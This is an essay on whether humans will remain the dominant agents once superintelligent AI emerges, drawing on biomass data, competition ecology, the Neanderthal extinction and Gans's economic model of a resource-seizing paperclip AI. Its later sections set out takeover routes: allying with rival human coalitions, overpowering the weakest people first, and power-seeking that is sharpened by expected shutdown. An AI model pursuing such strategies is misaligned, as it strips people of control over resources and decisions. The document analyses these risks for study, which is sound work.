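# Will humans remain the dominant agents once superintelligent AI or other non-human agents emerge?

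## What a dominant agent is and how humans came to hold the position

Humans decide what happens to most of Earth's contested resources, such as farmland, fresh water, fisheries, fuels and minerals. No other animal can reverse a human decision to drain a marsh or dam a river. Whether humans will keep this position is a question for ecologists, economists, philosophers, astronomers and researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. The question has become more pressing because several companies now say they intend to build machines more capable than any person. Companies, states, copied or altered human minds, and civilisations from elsewhere in space might also replace humans or share the position with them.

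An agent is anything that has goals and chooses actions to reach them, such as a person, an organisation that acts as a unit, or a machine that plans. A flood can take land, but it is not an agent because it has no goals. A dominant agent is an agent, or a class of agents, whose choices settle how contested resources are used and whom no other agent can overrule. Humans fit this definition only as a class, because others can usually block any single person or country.

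The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every field. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its makers or users intend. A very capable system may be well or badly aligned, and a well-aligned one may serve a whole population or only the few people who own it.

Displacement is the loss of the dominant position to another agent, by any route and whether or not humans survive. It could happen through a takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans against their will, or through gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as institutions stop needing them. It could also happen through a handover, in which people deliberately transfer final decision-making to AI.

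### Intelligence, numbers, survival and the final say

People discussing human dominance often conflate being the most intelligent, being the most numerous, surviving, and having the final say, but any one of these can easily be true of a species without the others.

The best chess programs have outplayed every human for about two decades and control nothing beyond the board. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue more generally that a system may excel at mathematics or software engineering and still have little influence outside the setting in which people use it. To judge whether an AI system could act on the world by itself, they look at its capability, autonomy, strategic competence, access to tools and infrastructure, and how long it can keep operating. Intelligence helps with some of these, but access depends on someone granting it or failing to guard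 it.

A species' abundance is even weaker evidence of dominance. Cattle make up about 38% of the mass of all mammals and people about 36%, according to the statistics publisher Our World in Data. There are so many cattle because people breed them, and people decide when they die. Cattle have done well at surviving as a species without having any control over what happens to them.

Humans might end up in a comparable position, numerous and comfortable but without the final say. Sienicki and Sienicki call this permanent disempowerment and distinguish it from two other extreme outcomes, extinction and irreversible collapse. Extinction means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. Irreversible collapse means that people survive but have permanently lost the capacity to rebuild a viable civilisation. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity has lost meaningful influence over the long-term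 course of civilisation and has no realistic way of regaining it, even if the population is large and prosperous. The outcomes can overlap, but evidence for one is not evidence for another. For example, a disaster could kill billions and still leave survivors able to recover.

Sienicki and Sienicki describe a route to powerlessness that needs no disaster. People and institutions pass decisions to automated systems because the systems look more capable, cheaper or more reliable. Each transfer may be sensible, but together they can weaken the institutions through which people challenge a decision or change the objectives behind it, until officials keep their formal authority but have little effect. Sienicki and Sienicki add that delegation alone is not disempowerment. People routinely hand decisions to doctors, pilots and machines, and they keep meaningful agency as long as they can in practice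 contest the results and revise the arrangement.

This gives a usable test of who has the final say, namely who can reverse a decision, but it does not give a measurement. Sienicki and Sienicki write human agency as a quantity between 0 and 1, but they do not calibrate the scale or specify how influence is divided among people. It would be hard to place a world on this scale if only fifty of its eight billion people could overrule the machines. Their outcome is also narrower than displacement because it requires the loss to be permanent, whereas another agent could displace people for a century before they regained the final say.

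### A claim in two parts

One account holds that humans are the only dominant agents on Earth because nobody else competes seriously for the resources they want. Forecasts depend mostly on whether this explanation is right. If it is, the arrival of a serious competitor would immediately put the human position at risk. If something else keeps humans dominant, they could remain so even after a competitor arrives.

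Ecologists have produced most of the numbers relevant to describing humans as dominant. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*, used hundreds of studies to estimate the mass of every major group of living things. They measured mass in carbon so that differences in water content would not distort the comparison. Methods varied by group. For ocean microbes, for example, researchers measure the concentration of cells at sampled sites, average it for each depth range, multiply by the volume of water, and convert cells to carbon.

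The total came to about 550 gigatonnes of carbon (a gigatonne is a billion tonnes). Humans account for about 0.06, livestock for 0.1 and all wild mammals for 0.007. Humans outweigh wild mammals almost nine times over, and humans and livestock together outweigh them more than twenty times over. Yet humans are only about one part in nine thousand of living mass. A single species of Antarctic krill weighs nearly as much as humanity, and so do the world's termites. If mass determined dominance, plants would be dominant, since they hold some 450 of the 550 gigatonnes.

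We can learn more about human choices from the change over time. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that the total mass of wild land mammals was roughly seven times its present level before the extinctions of large animals about 50,000 to 3,000 years ago. Total mammal mass has since risen about fourfold, because the gain in humans and their animals exceeded the loss of wild mammals. Total plant mass has fallen by about half since before civilisation. The figures for earlier periods are weak. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* criticises how readily others have repeated them, since the starting value for wild mammals comes from a single 2008 estimate. The researcher who made that estimate used the inputs he considered most reasonable, and Bar-On and colleagues themselves warned that such values are very hard to estimate.

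The record is better for the period since 1850. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon et al., 2025) estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as humans and domesticated mammals together. Humans and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes, while the wild total has fallen by more than half, to 60 million tonnes according to a press release from the Weizmann Institute, where the group works. These totals fit Our World in Data's breakdown, based on the group's work, in which humans make up 36% of mammal mass, livestock and pets 59%, and wild mammals 5%.

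The 2018 census implies almost the same split, but the agreement is weaker evidence because the biologist Ron Milo worked on both projects. In a more informative outside challenge, Luca Santini and colleagues used local population densities to estimate the mass of 158 wild species at 55 million tonnes. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) answered in *Reply to Santini et al* that the method gives implausibly large populations, and that ten species supplied about 85% of the total. The dispute hardly matters here, because adding all of Santini's figure to the 60 million tonnes would still leave wild mammals at about a tenth of the weight of people and their animals.

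Milo's group has also measured biomass movement, which is mass multiplied by the distance it travels. *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* (Milo and co-workers, 2025) reports that human movement, including travel in vehicles, is about 40 times that of all wild birds, land arthropods and wild land mammals combined. Human movement on foot is about six times theirs. The estimates are uncertain by about threefold for the wild land animals and 1.3-fold for people, which is too little to close the fortyfold gap. Marine animals still have the largest biomass movement of any group of living things, though fishing and whaling have halved it since 1850.

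### The human share of plant growth

Mass is a stock. Competition is mostly over flows, and the flow on which nearly all land animals depend is the yearly growth of plants, which ecologists call net primary production. Krausmann, Erb and colleagues (2013), in *Global human appropriation of net primary production doubled in the 20th century*, calculated how much of it people take. Their measure has two parts:

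human appropriation = (potential growth − actual growth) + harvest

Potential growth is what natural vegetation would produce if people had left the land alone. Nobody can observe this directly, so Krausmann and colleagues simulated it with a global vegetation model. The term in brackets is the growth lost because a field or a road has replaced a forest. Harvest covers crops, timber, grazed forage and vegetation burned in fires that people start.

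By this measure humans took 6.9 gigatonnes of carbon in 1910, or 13% of potential growth, and 14.8 gigatonnes in 2005, or 25%. Appropriation grew far more slowly than population, which almost quadrupled, or economic output, which grew about seventeenfold. When Krausmann and colleagues varied their assumptions about harvests, soil erosion and deforestation, appropriation still roughly doubled over the century, growing by 99% to 129%. The 25% figure depends more on the simulated baseline for potential growth.

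Cropland is an example of near-total control of a resource. Over the century, the growth lost through conversion to cropland fell from 49% to 21% of potential plant growth, while the harvest rose from 41% to 69%. The total was 90% at both dates. Farmers in 1910 already kept other species from nine-tenths of what their fields could have grown, and later farmers increased the share they could eat or sell.

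Later estimates are higher. *How Circular Can the Chemical Industry Sector Be(come)?* cites work by Katherine Richardson and colleagues that puts the human share at 30%, and the summary of Arcadia Foundation's *Planetary Health Check 2025* (2025) gives the same figure. Much of the difference may come from the baselines. Richardson's framework compares human use with plant growth in the Holocene, the mild period since the last ice age, which *Identifying the safe operating space for food systems* gives as 55 gigatonnes of carbon a year. Krausmann's baseline for 2005 is higher, partly because extra carbon dioxide speeds up plant growth. Dividing Krausmann's 14.8 gigatonnes by 55 gives 27%, so about two of the five percentage points of apparent increase come from the choice of baseline.

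Human pressure on land also no longer comes mainly from taking more of it. *Land use intensification increasingly drives the spatiotemporal patterns* (Kastner et al., 2022) maps human appropriation from 1910 to 2010 and finds that its global growth slowed, while more intensive use of existing land became the main cause of change. *Breaching planetary boundaries* (Stenzel, Ben Uri et al., 2025) combines human appropriation with an index of ecological disruption, simulates both for every year since 1600, and concludes that 60% of the land surface is now past the point at which local ecosystems start to degrade.

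These measurements support the description of humans as dominant well. No other species takes anywhere near a quarter of the plant growth on land, and where people farm, they take almost all of it. The remaining three-quarters is not an objection, because dominance concerns contested resources, and much of the remainder grows where people have little use for it or have decided to leave it alone. A stronger objection is that much of the human effect was unintended. Hunters who killed the last large animals of a region did not set out to end a species. Humans can overrule every other animal, but they do not act as a unit, and they control the result less than one might assume from the measurements.

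The explanation that "nobody competes seriously" with humans is harder to defend, because other species do compete with people, and some compete well. *The global burden of pathogens and pests on major food crops* (Savary et al., 2019) estimated that pests and diseases destroy between about 17% and 30% of the harvest of five staple crops. The explanation holds only if "seriously" means competing as an agent that can plan, respond to human countermeasures and win. No other species does that, but the absence of such competitors itself needs explaining, since human ancestors lived for millions of years among predators and rivals that they could not push aside.

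### Individual intelligence

The most familiar explanation is that humans are more intelligent than other animals. A human brain has about three times the volume of a chimpanzee's. Steven Pinker (2010), in *The cognitive niche*, argues that reasoning lets people overcome other species' defences faster than those species can evolve new ones. Plants and animals protect themselves with poisons, shells, speed and camouflage, which change only over many generations. People can reason about cause and effect to devise a trap or a way of cooking out a toxin within a single lifetime. Pinker also argues that reasoning evolved together with language and cooperation, each of which made the others more useful.

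*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann et al., 2007) examines how large the human lead is before culture has had time to add to it. Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as finding a hidden reward, picking the larger of two quantities and choosing a tool that would work. Six concerned other individuals, including following a gaze, understanding a pointing gesture and learning a solution by watching someone else.

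On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees both answered correctly in about 68% of trials, and the orangutans in 59%. The chimpanzees did much better than the children on one task that required a tool. On the social tasks, the children scored about 74%, and both kinds of ape about half that. If people had a general advantage in intelligence from the start, the children should have beaten the chimpanzees on the physical tasks too. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that a special skill at learning from others sets young humans apart, and that their other abilities can grow from it.

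Frans de Waal and colleagues objected in a 2008 letter, *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes*, that only the children had testers of their own species, which could have lowered the apes' scores on the tasks where they fell behind. Age is another problem, because many of the apes were adolescents or adults, and a toddler who ties with a grown chimpanzee may later far surpass it, with or without teaching. The battery is good evidence against a large, general, inborn lead that is present by the age of two, but it doesn't show how much of the adult lead comes from a better brain and how much from learning from other people.

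### Cumulative culture and cooperation

Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich argued in *The Cultural Niche* (2011) that humans owe their success mostly to learning from other people. Humans live in a wider range of habitats than any other land vertebrate, and in the authors' view no individual is clever enough to work out how to survive in most of them. People rely instead on cumulative culture. Each generation copies the techniques of the last, keeps small improvements and passes them on, until a group has tools that none of its members could have invented and whose workings few of them understand.

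In the 1840s, ice trapped Sir John Franklin's expedition near King William Island in the Canadian Arctic. The men were experienced and well equipped, and they had two winters in which to learn, but all of them died. Inuit had lived in the same area for centuries because they had inherited a large body of knowledge that the expedition lacked, about hunting seals on sea ice, clothing, snow houses and lamps that burn fat.

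The same paper describes a second, opposite case, in which a population lost techniques it already had. An epidemic in the 1820s killed many of the older and more knowledgeable members of an isolated Inuit population in north-west Greenland. The survivors' brains had not changed, but they could no longer make kayaks, fish spears or bows. They had seen these things in use and badly needed them, yet they could not work out how to make them on their own. They recovered the techniques only some forty years later, when other Inuit arrived and showed them how.

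These cases are informative but selected, and systematic tests have given mixed results. *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (Michelle Kline and Boyd, 2010) compared fishing tools across ten Pacific societies and found that larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complex ones, as expected if culture accumulates faster among more people. *Causes of Toolkit Variation Among Hunter-Gatherers* (Mark Collard and colleagues, 2005) compared hunter-gatherer groups and found that the riskiness of the environment predicted their tools, while population size did not.

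Using knowledge to build a dam or field an army also requires thousands of unrelated people to work together. Boyd and Richerson have long argued that culture explains this cooperation too. In their account, groups that had cooperative norms and punished people who broke them tended to outlast or absorb other groups, so the norms spread. This part of the theory is more contested than the part about technique. If it is right, the dominant agents on Earth are populations that share knowledge and rules, rather than individual humans.

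### Rivals of their own making

In *How Did Humans Evolve?* (1990), the zoologist Richard Alexander argued that human ancestors gained so much control over predators, food and exposure to weather that other humans became the chief threat to their lives. Mark Flinn, David Geary and Carol Ward developed the idea in *Ecological dominance, social competition, and coalitionary arms races* (2005). They argued that weapons, fire and group hunting reduced deaths from environmental causes, and populations grew until groups were competing with one another. Success then went to those who could form alliances, keep them together and anticipate what rivals would do. Because the rivals were evolving the same skills, each improvement created pressure for more.

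On this model, the second part of the two-part claim has cause and effect partly backwards. Humans hold their position partly because they lack competitors, but they lack them because they defeated or outlasted them (other kinds of human, such as Neanderthals, are also gone). The remaining competition moved inside the species, where it became fiercer.

It is uncertain whether this rivalry built the human brain. Drew Bailey and Geary (2009), in *Hominid Brain Evolution*, compared 175 fossil skulls with estimates of the climate and population density where and when each individual lived. Population density, their stand-in for social competition, predicted skull capacity best. Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner (2018) reached a different conclusion in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, which modelled the brain and body sizes evolution would favour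 under various mixtures of challenges. The mixture that reproduced human brain and body sizes was about 60% ecological problems, such as finding food, 30% cooperation and 10% competition between groups. Competition between individuals contributed almost nothing. The result depends on how the model represents the energy brains need, but it is a serious problem for the theory that an arms race produced human intelligence. It is much less of a problem for Alexander's other point, that once humans had mastered their surroundings, their most dangerous opponents were other humans.

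### What kind of rival could succeed

These explanations overlap, and each could be partly true of different periods, but they lead to different expectations about who could displace humans.

If humans became dominant mainly through individual intelligence, the rival to watch for is a single mind well above the human level. It might need few allies and little time, since it could outthink human defenders much as hunters outthought their prey. The argument that a superintelligence would stand to people as people stand to apes relies heavily on this explanation of human dominance.

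If humans became dominant through cumulative culture and cooperation, a single highly intelligent agent working alone is less alarming. Franklin's officers were no less intelligent than the Inuit around them, but they still died in the Arctic. A successful rival would need a store of tested knowledge, a quick and accurate way to pass it on, and the ability to coordinate in large numbers. Companies and states already have some of this, though they still depend on human members. AI systems could have all of it. They learn from the written record of human culture, so they start with much of what people have accumulated, and one copy of a system can receive what another has learned without years of teaching. On this view, a large number of machines no cleverer than people might be a stronger rival than one brilliant machine working alone.

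The ecological dominance model emphasizes competition among humans. A new agent would enter a world of rival coalitions, some of which would want it as an ally. It could gain resources and authority from them without having to defeat humanity as a whole, because humans have seldom all acted together. Its allies might see their human rivals as the greater danger until they could no longer take back what they had given it.

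## How competition for resources removes, shrinks or spares the weaker side

Anyone who says humans are dominant because they have no serious competitor is assuming that such a competitor would end their dominance. Ecologists have worked for about a century on a simpler version of this problem, in which two populations live on the same limited supply and one is better at using it. The weaker population may vanish, shrink or survive almost unharmed, and fairly simple mathematics distinguishes the three cases. The mathematics covers only population size and survival. Economists have also modelled agents strong enough to take what others hold.

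### Gause's experiments and Hardin's rule

In *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), the Soviet biologist Georgy Gause reported experiments on two single-celled animals, *Paramecium aurelia* and the larger *Paramecium caudatum*. He kept them in small tubes and fed both on the same bacteria. Each day he replaced the liquid and food to keep the supply constant, and took out a tenth of the animals to count them. Because the species differ in size, he compared their total volumes.

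In one set of tubes, *P. aurelia* levelled off at 105 units of volume when it lived alone, and *P. caudatum* at 64. When they shared a tube, both grew for five days, until together they were eating all the food. After that, either could grow only if the other shrank. Each daily removal made room for both, but *P. aurelia* multiplied faster and took more of it, so *P. caudatum* dwindled until none remained.

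Which species won depended on the conditions. The bacteria in these tubes gave off waste that held *P. caudatum* back. Without that species of bacterium, *P. caudatum* multiplied faster but *P. aurelia* tolerated waste better, so either could win, depending on whether growth rate or waste tolerance mattered more. *P. caudatum* also survived beside a third species, *Paramecium bursaria*. According to Macmillan's *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?*, a textbook summary of the experiments, *P. bursaria* fed mainly on yeast and the other two mainly on floating bacteria.

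The American biologist Garrett Hardin (1960), in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*, summarized the general rule as "Complete competitors cannot coexist." Competitive exclusion means that two species that depend on the same limiting resource in the same way cannot both persist indefinitely. Hardin illustrated this with an imaginary bank that has two depositors, one earning 2% interest and the other 2.01%. Whenever their joint balance reaches two million dollars, the bank takes one million, in proportion to what each holds. The depositor with the higher rate eventually has all the money, however small the gap between the rates.

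The rule does not specify how long exclusion takes. At Hardin's rates, the ratio of the second depositor's balance to the first's would double about every 7,000 years. That is fast enough to matter in evolution but too slow for anyone planning for the next century to notice.

Hardin also admitted that no experiment can refute the rule by itself. If two similar species live side by side for years, a believer in the rule will look for a difference in how they live and usually find one. He thought ecologists should test the rule as part of a larger theory, much as physicists cannot test Newton's first law in isolation because gravity acts everywhere. Even careful experiments left much unexplained. Thomas Park and his collaborators kept two species of flour beetle together in closed containers for more than a decade. One species always died out, but under some fixed conditions the losing species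 varied from one trial to another.

*Competitive Exclusion* (1960), a reply published in the same journal a few months later, warned that a trite maxim could lead people to neglect important evidence. *Coexistence of Species Competing for Shared Resources* (Armstrong and McGehee, 1976) showed that the mathematical proofs of the rule relied on the restrictive assumption that growth rates respond linearly to resources. Without that assumption, any number of species can coexist on four resources in the paper's model. The rule is therefore a poor basis for predicting that one of two competitors must disappear, though it is a good reason to ask what keeps them apart.

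### When each side persists

The standard equations for two competitors carry the names of Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, who worked on them in the 1920s and early 1930s. In Gause's notation they are:

dN₁/dt = b₁N₁ × (K₁ − N₁ − αN₂) / K₁

dN₂/dt = b₂N₂ × (K₂ − N₂ − βN₁) / K₂

N₁ and N₂ are the sizes of the two populations, t is time, and dN/dt is the rate at which a population grows or shrinks. The growth coefficient b is how fast a population would multiply with unlimited room. K is the carrying capacity, the largest population the environment can support when the other species is absent. The competition coefficient α is the number of places for species 1 that one member of species 2 uses up, and β is the number of places for species 2 that one member of species 1 uses up.

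The two coefficients can differ greatly. In one of Gause's experiments, one *Stylonychia*, a single-celled animal, took up the room of 5.5 *P. caudatum*, while one *P. caudatum* took up the room of only 0.12 *Stylonychia*. When he changed the food, the imbalance reversed.

To find out whether species 1 can persist, suppose it is very rare and species 2 has filled the environment. Then N₁ is close to zero and N₂ equals K₂, so the bracket in the first equation is close to K₁ − αK₂. Species 1 recovers if this is positive, which means K₁ > αK₂. By the same reasoning, species 2 recovers from rarity if K₂ > βK₁.

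If both conditions hold, both species persist. If only one holds, the species that can recover eliminates the other. If neither holds, whichever species has a sufficient head start wins. When both persist, they settle where both growth rates are zero:

N₁ = (K₁ − αK₂) / (1 − αβ)  and  N₂ = (K₂ − βK₁) / (1 − αβ)

The growth coefficients do not appear in these conditions. They affect only how quickly the outcome arrives, unless something keeps removing members of both populations, in which case they can also affect which species wins. Gause removed some of both species from his tubes every day. He estimated from food consumption that one unit of *P. caudatum* took up as much room as 1.64 units of *P. aurelia*. The maximum population of *P. caudatum*, 64 units, would therefore take up the room of 105 units of *P. aurelia*, which was the most a tube could support. This put the pair exactly on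 the border between coexistence and exclusion, and the daily removals favoured the species that replaced its losses faster.

The same equations can describe humans and a newcomer. The numbers in the table are illustrative. Humans have a carrying capacity of 10, in arbitrary units, in every row.

| Newcomer's capacity | Cost to humans per unit of newcomer (α) | Cost to newcomer per unit of humans (β) | Humans settle at | Newcomer settles at |
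|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 6.1 | 39.4 |
| 40 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 39.8 |
| 40 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 40 |
| 120 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 120 |
| 40 | 0.5 | 5 | Depends on the start | Depends on the start |

In the first row, 40 units of newcomer use up about 4 of the 10 places for humans, so humans shrink to about 6.1. They persist as long as each unit uses up less than 0.25 of a place, which is 10 divided by 40. At 0.5 they disappear. In the fourth row, the newcomer is no more harmful per unit than in the first, but it is three times as large, which is enough to exclude humans.

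Wild mammals since 1850 resemble the first two rows. Their total weight has fallen by more than half while people and livestock multiplied, but they have not disappeared. They also have no control over what happens to their remaining habitat. Humans at 6.1 might be in the same position, or they might still be able to overrule the newcomer. The equations don't distinguish between these cases because they have no term for authority.

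### What makes coexistence last

The ecologist Peter Chesson, in *Mechanisms of maintenance of species diversity* (2000), defined stable coexistence by the rate at which species recover after becoming rare. Equalizing mechanisms help species coexist by reducing the difference in their average fitness. Stabilizing mechanisms help by making each species limit its own growth more than the other's, usually because the two live in different ways. Chesson argued that lasting coexistence always needs some stabilization.

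In a later chapter, Chesson, in *Ecological Niches and Diversity Maintenance*, gives the condition for two species:

ρ < κ₁/κ₂ < 1/ρ

Here ρ measures how far the species overlap in the resources they use, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). A species' average fitness, κ, is how well suited it is to the environment compared with its competitors. The more the species overlap, the more evenly matched they must be to coexist. With an overlap of two-thirds, a species more than one and a half times as fit as its competitor excludes it.

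In the first row of the table, the overlap (the square root of αβ) is 0.1, so humans could withstand a newcomer with up to ten times their fitness, and this one has only four times. When the newcomer's harm to humans rises to 0.5, the overlap rises to about 0.22, which lowers the limit to about 4.5. The newcomer's advantage rises to about 8.9, so humans die out.

This suggests two ways to protect a weaker side. One is to handicap the stronger side, as a predator does when it eats mostly the better competitor. A tax or cap on the newcomer would do this, but only while somebody could enforce it. The other is to keep the two sides' needs apart, which requires less enforcement. If their needs overlapped completely, a handicap would have to make the two sides exactly equal competitors, and even then neither would tend to recover after a setback.

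In *Chesson's coexistence theory*, Barabás, D'Andrea and Stump (2018) warn that ecologists often stretch the theory too far, for example by claiming it proves that arbitrarily similar species can coexist stably. They also note that the general theory assumes small fluctuations in an environment whose statistical properties stay the same. A newcomer that kept improving would break that assumption, because its advantage would eventually exceed any fixed limit.

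### The Neanderthals

The closest known precedent for the displacement of humans is the disappearance of the Neanderthals, who had lived in Europe and western Asia for several hundred thousand years. They died out roughly 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans' spread into Europe. *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion* (Banks, d'Errico and colleagues, 2008) examines whether climate or competition was responsible.

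Banks and colleagues combined dated archaeological sites from three climatic phases with simulations of temperature and rainfall. They then used an algorithm to infer the conditions in which each population could live. In the last phase, which was mild, the conditions Neanderthals had tolerated during the preceding cold phase became more widespread, so climate should have let them expand. Instead, they retreated to a small area near the Mediterranean while modern humans spread across central and southern Europe. The researchers concluded that competition drove the Neanderthals out.

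The study is good evidence against a simple climate explanation but weaker evidence for competition. The decisive projection can be checked against only five Neanderthal sites, and it doesn't beat chance at the usual 5% level in any of the three versions of the test in the study's table, contrary to the accompanying text. The study also didn't measure competition directly. Its case for competition rests on ruling out one other explanation and on modern humans having expanded at the right time.

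In *Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction* (2020), the climate scientist Axel Timmermann simulated climate, food, migration and interbreeding together. He obtained a realistic extinction only when he made modern humans considerably better than Neanderthals at exploiting scarce food.

*A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration* (Kolodny and Feldman, 2017) showed that modern humans could have replaced Neanderthals without any advantage. Its model divides Europe into a fixed number of territories, each holding one band of people. At every step, a random band dies out and a copy of another random band takes its place. Occasionally the replacement comes from Africa, where all the bands are modern humans.

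In Kolodny and Feldman's model, Neanderthals still always disappear when migration runs only from Africa to Europe, because more modern humans can arrive if those in Europe die out, but no more Neanderthals can. When migration runs in both directions, the larger population is more likely to replace the other, and its chance of doing so is greater than its share of the total population.

They checked whether chance could have produced the replacement within the 12,000 years they assumed the two populations overlapped. With 5,000 people in bands of 50, the data would rule out the model only if a territory changed hands less than about once in 500 years, a chance of at most 5% per generation. Studies of recent traditional societies found rates between 2% and 30%, though those groups were much larger and more settled. Chance therefore remains a possible explanation, but random replacement is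 slow, so a shorter overlap would make it harder to defend.

The neutral model assumes that neither group was superior, but they still compete because two bands cannot hold the same territory. In Chesson's terms, their niches overlap completely and their fitness is equal. Modern humans and Neanderthals also interbred, and *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* describes how repeated immigration from a much larger population could have absorbed the Neanderthals. Geography also affected how long Neanderthals survived. *Regional impacts of climate change and its relevance to human evolution* reports that they survived longest, perhaps until 36,000 years ago, in southern Iberia, which modern humans had not yet colonised.

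Some form of competition fits the evidence better than climate alone, but the evidence does not show that modern humans were more capable. A population can be displaced by an equally capable one that has more members to draw on and keeps arriving, so human abilities may not be enough to protect the human position.

### Agents that can take by force

Paramecia compete by eating the food first, but people can also seize what others already have. *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (2007), by the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, models this kind of seizure in an economy without property rights. Agents have a fixed order of strength, and a stronger agent can take resources from a weaker one. Taking uses up no resources, and the weak cannot band together.

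The economist Joshua Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, added an AI to this jungle to examine Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which converts the whole Earth into paperclips and factories. Gans used a version of the model in which a strong agent can rob any number of weaker ones. His first proposition assumes that the AI is stronger than every human and would still gain from one more unit even if it already held everything. The only stable outcome is then that the AI takes everything, even if it has no hostility towards people, because any other allocation would leave some human with a resource that the AI would gain from and can seize.

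The result changes if the AI's wants are limited. If the economy has 100 units of resources and the AI has no use for more than 30, it takes 30 and leaves 70. This is still a jungle, so the strongest human takes as much of the 70 as they want, then the next strongest does the same, and the weakest people may get nothing. Humans as a class would survive, and some might live well, but they would hold the 70 units only because the AI did not want them.

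An AI with limited wants may also come to want more. Gans points out that a paperclip maker that can use only certain metals, and so has no reason to take forests, has a reason to invest in technology that turns other materials into paperclips. It has a reason to keep investing until an extra unit of investment yields no more than one extra unit of resources. He also cites Bostrom's argument that an AI with even a modest goal, such as making exactly one million paperclips, could consume vast resources if it kept checking its count.

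Gans then dropped the assumption that the AI starts out strong. It now has to spend resources to gain strength. Let f(s) be what humans of strength s hold, and let c(y) be the cost of reaching strength y. The AI chooses y to maximise what it can seize from everyone weaker, minus the cost:

∫₀ʸ f(s) ds − c(y)

If people at every level of strength hold more resources than the extra amount the AI needs to overpower them, the AI eventually overpowers everyone, even if it starts with almost nothing. It gains from the weakest people first and uses those gains to overcome the next weakest. Gans includes clever trading as well as violence among the ways to do this. But if, from some level of strength upward, overpowering people takes more resources than it yields, the AI stops there and the stronger humans keep what they have. Making resources harder to seize therefore matters even against an agent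 that can eventually outgrow everyone.

### An AI that might hold itself back

Gans argues that a paperclip AI might choose not to become powerful. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other, specialised AIs, so to gain power it must switch on one that specialises in gaining power. The paperclip AI would then face the same problem with this specialist that humans face with the paperclip AI. The specialist would be stronger, have different goals and want more resources than the paperclip AI could spare, so it would keep everything for itself and no paperclips would get made. A sufficiently intelligent paperclip AI would foresee this and never switch the specialist on.

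The AI would still switch on other AIs that do research, because they could not seize its resources. It would have to get whatever it needed by voluntary trade, and Gans concludes that its existence could not make humans worse off.

Gans considers two objections to his argument for restraint. The first is that an AI might be better than humans at designing a successor that shares its goals. He doubts this, because a specialist that could never be certain its job was done would have reason to keep gathering power. The second is that an AI might improve itself directly, without creating a separate agent, and keep its original goals. Gans says his paper cannot settle whether this is possible. If it is, his argument fails and the AI again seeks maximum strength.

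A simpler problem is that a company, a government or a criminal could build a power-seeking AI directly, and the proposition places no limit on them. The argument also assumes that restraint leaves the paperclip AI with something worth protecting. If it expected its makers to shut it down soon, it would lose little by risking a dangerous successor. The AI might still restrain itself, but it would be unwise to rely on that.

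The ban on coalitions is a more serious limitation of the whole jungle model. If agents fought one at a time, lions and bears would rank above people. Humans overcame such animals partly by sharing knowledge and cooperating, which the model excludes. It therefore exaggerates how easily one strong AI could take humanity's resources, and it would also underestimate what many weaker AIs could take by acting together.

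### Whether a lack of rivals explains dominance

In Hardin's bank, one depositor outgrows the other until only the first has any money. A visitor who arrived near the end might wrongly conclude that the depositor was rich because there were no rivals. Competitive exclusion removes the losers and much of the evidence that they competed. The absence of serious rivals to humans today therefore fits the ecological dominance model, in which humans lack rivals because they defeated or outlasted them.

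Hardin observed that a monopoly gives its owner power, which the owner uses to protect and extend the monopoly. Humans may likewise have used the resources they won from early rivals to keep new rivals from appearing.

Humans would then have the advantage of being established when a new competitor arrives, and the last row of the table shows how strong this advantage can be. Each unit of humans takes up 5 units of the newcomer's room, so when humans fill the environment, a small newcomer dies out even though its carrying capacity is four times theirs. The two sides have an unstable balance at about 6.7 units each. If the newcomer gets far enough past that point, humans die out instead.

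An established advantage protects people only if they use it, and they are not using theirs to keep AI small. They are building AI and supplying it with electricity and capital, and may continue until they can no longer stop it. The two-part claim is therefore correct that a serious competitor is a danger, but wrong if it implies that the competitor's arrival decides the outcome. The outcome depends on how much the two sides' needs overlap, how much a side would lose by taking resources by force, and whether people restrain the newcomer while they still can.

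### Where the comparison with ecology fails

α and β are constant in the basic equations, but they changed even in Gause's tubes. During the first days, *P. aurelia* helped *P. caudatum* to grow, apparently because the mixture of animals and bacteria suited it better, and Gause put β at about −1. Within days, as food ran short, β had risen to 0.61, which meant that *P. aurelia* was now competing with *P. caudatum*. A newcomer's early benefits are therefore weak evidence about what will happen when it is large and resources are scarce.

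Agents can change these coefficients on purpose. Hardin noted that business people who fear losing a contest form cartels, lobby for protective laws or sell a slightly different product, and that societies pass laws against monopolies to keep competition from reaching its natural end. Unlike paramecia, agents can also bargain and trade, and each side may gain more from trading with the other than from harming it.

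Humans and machines can change what they need, though not equally easily. People need food, water, breathable air and a narrow range of temperatures. A machine could in principle reduce its overlap with human needs by running in a desert or in space, or increase it by learning to use materials that only people use now. Yang and Zhai (2025), in *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics*, imagine deciding whether to replace a green space with a charging station. An AI with needs of its own would benefit from the station without being harmed by the worse air.

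Planning can help or harm the weaker side. Unlike a paramecium, an agent with foresight may spare a weaker neighbour because it values the neighbour or expects to need it, or may attack a neighbour that is not yet competing with it because of what that neighbour could become.

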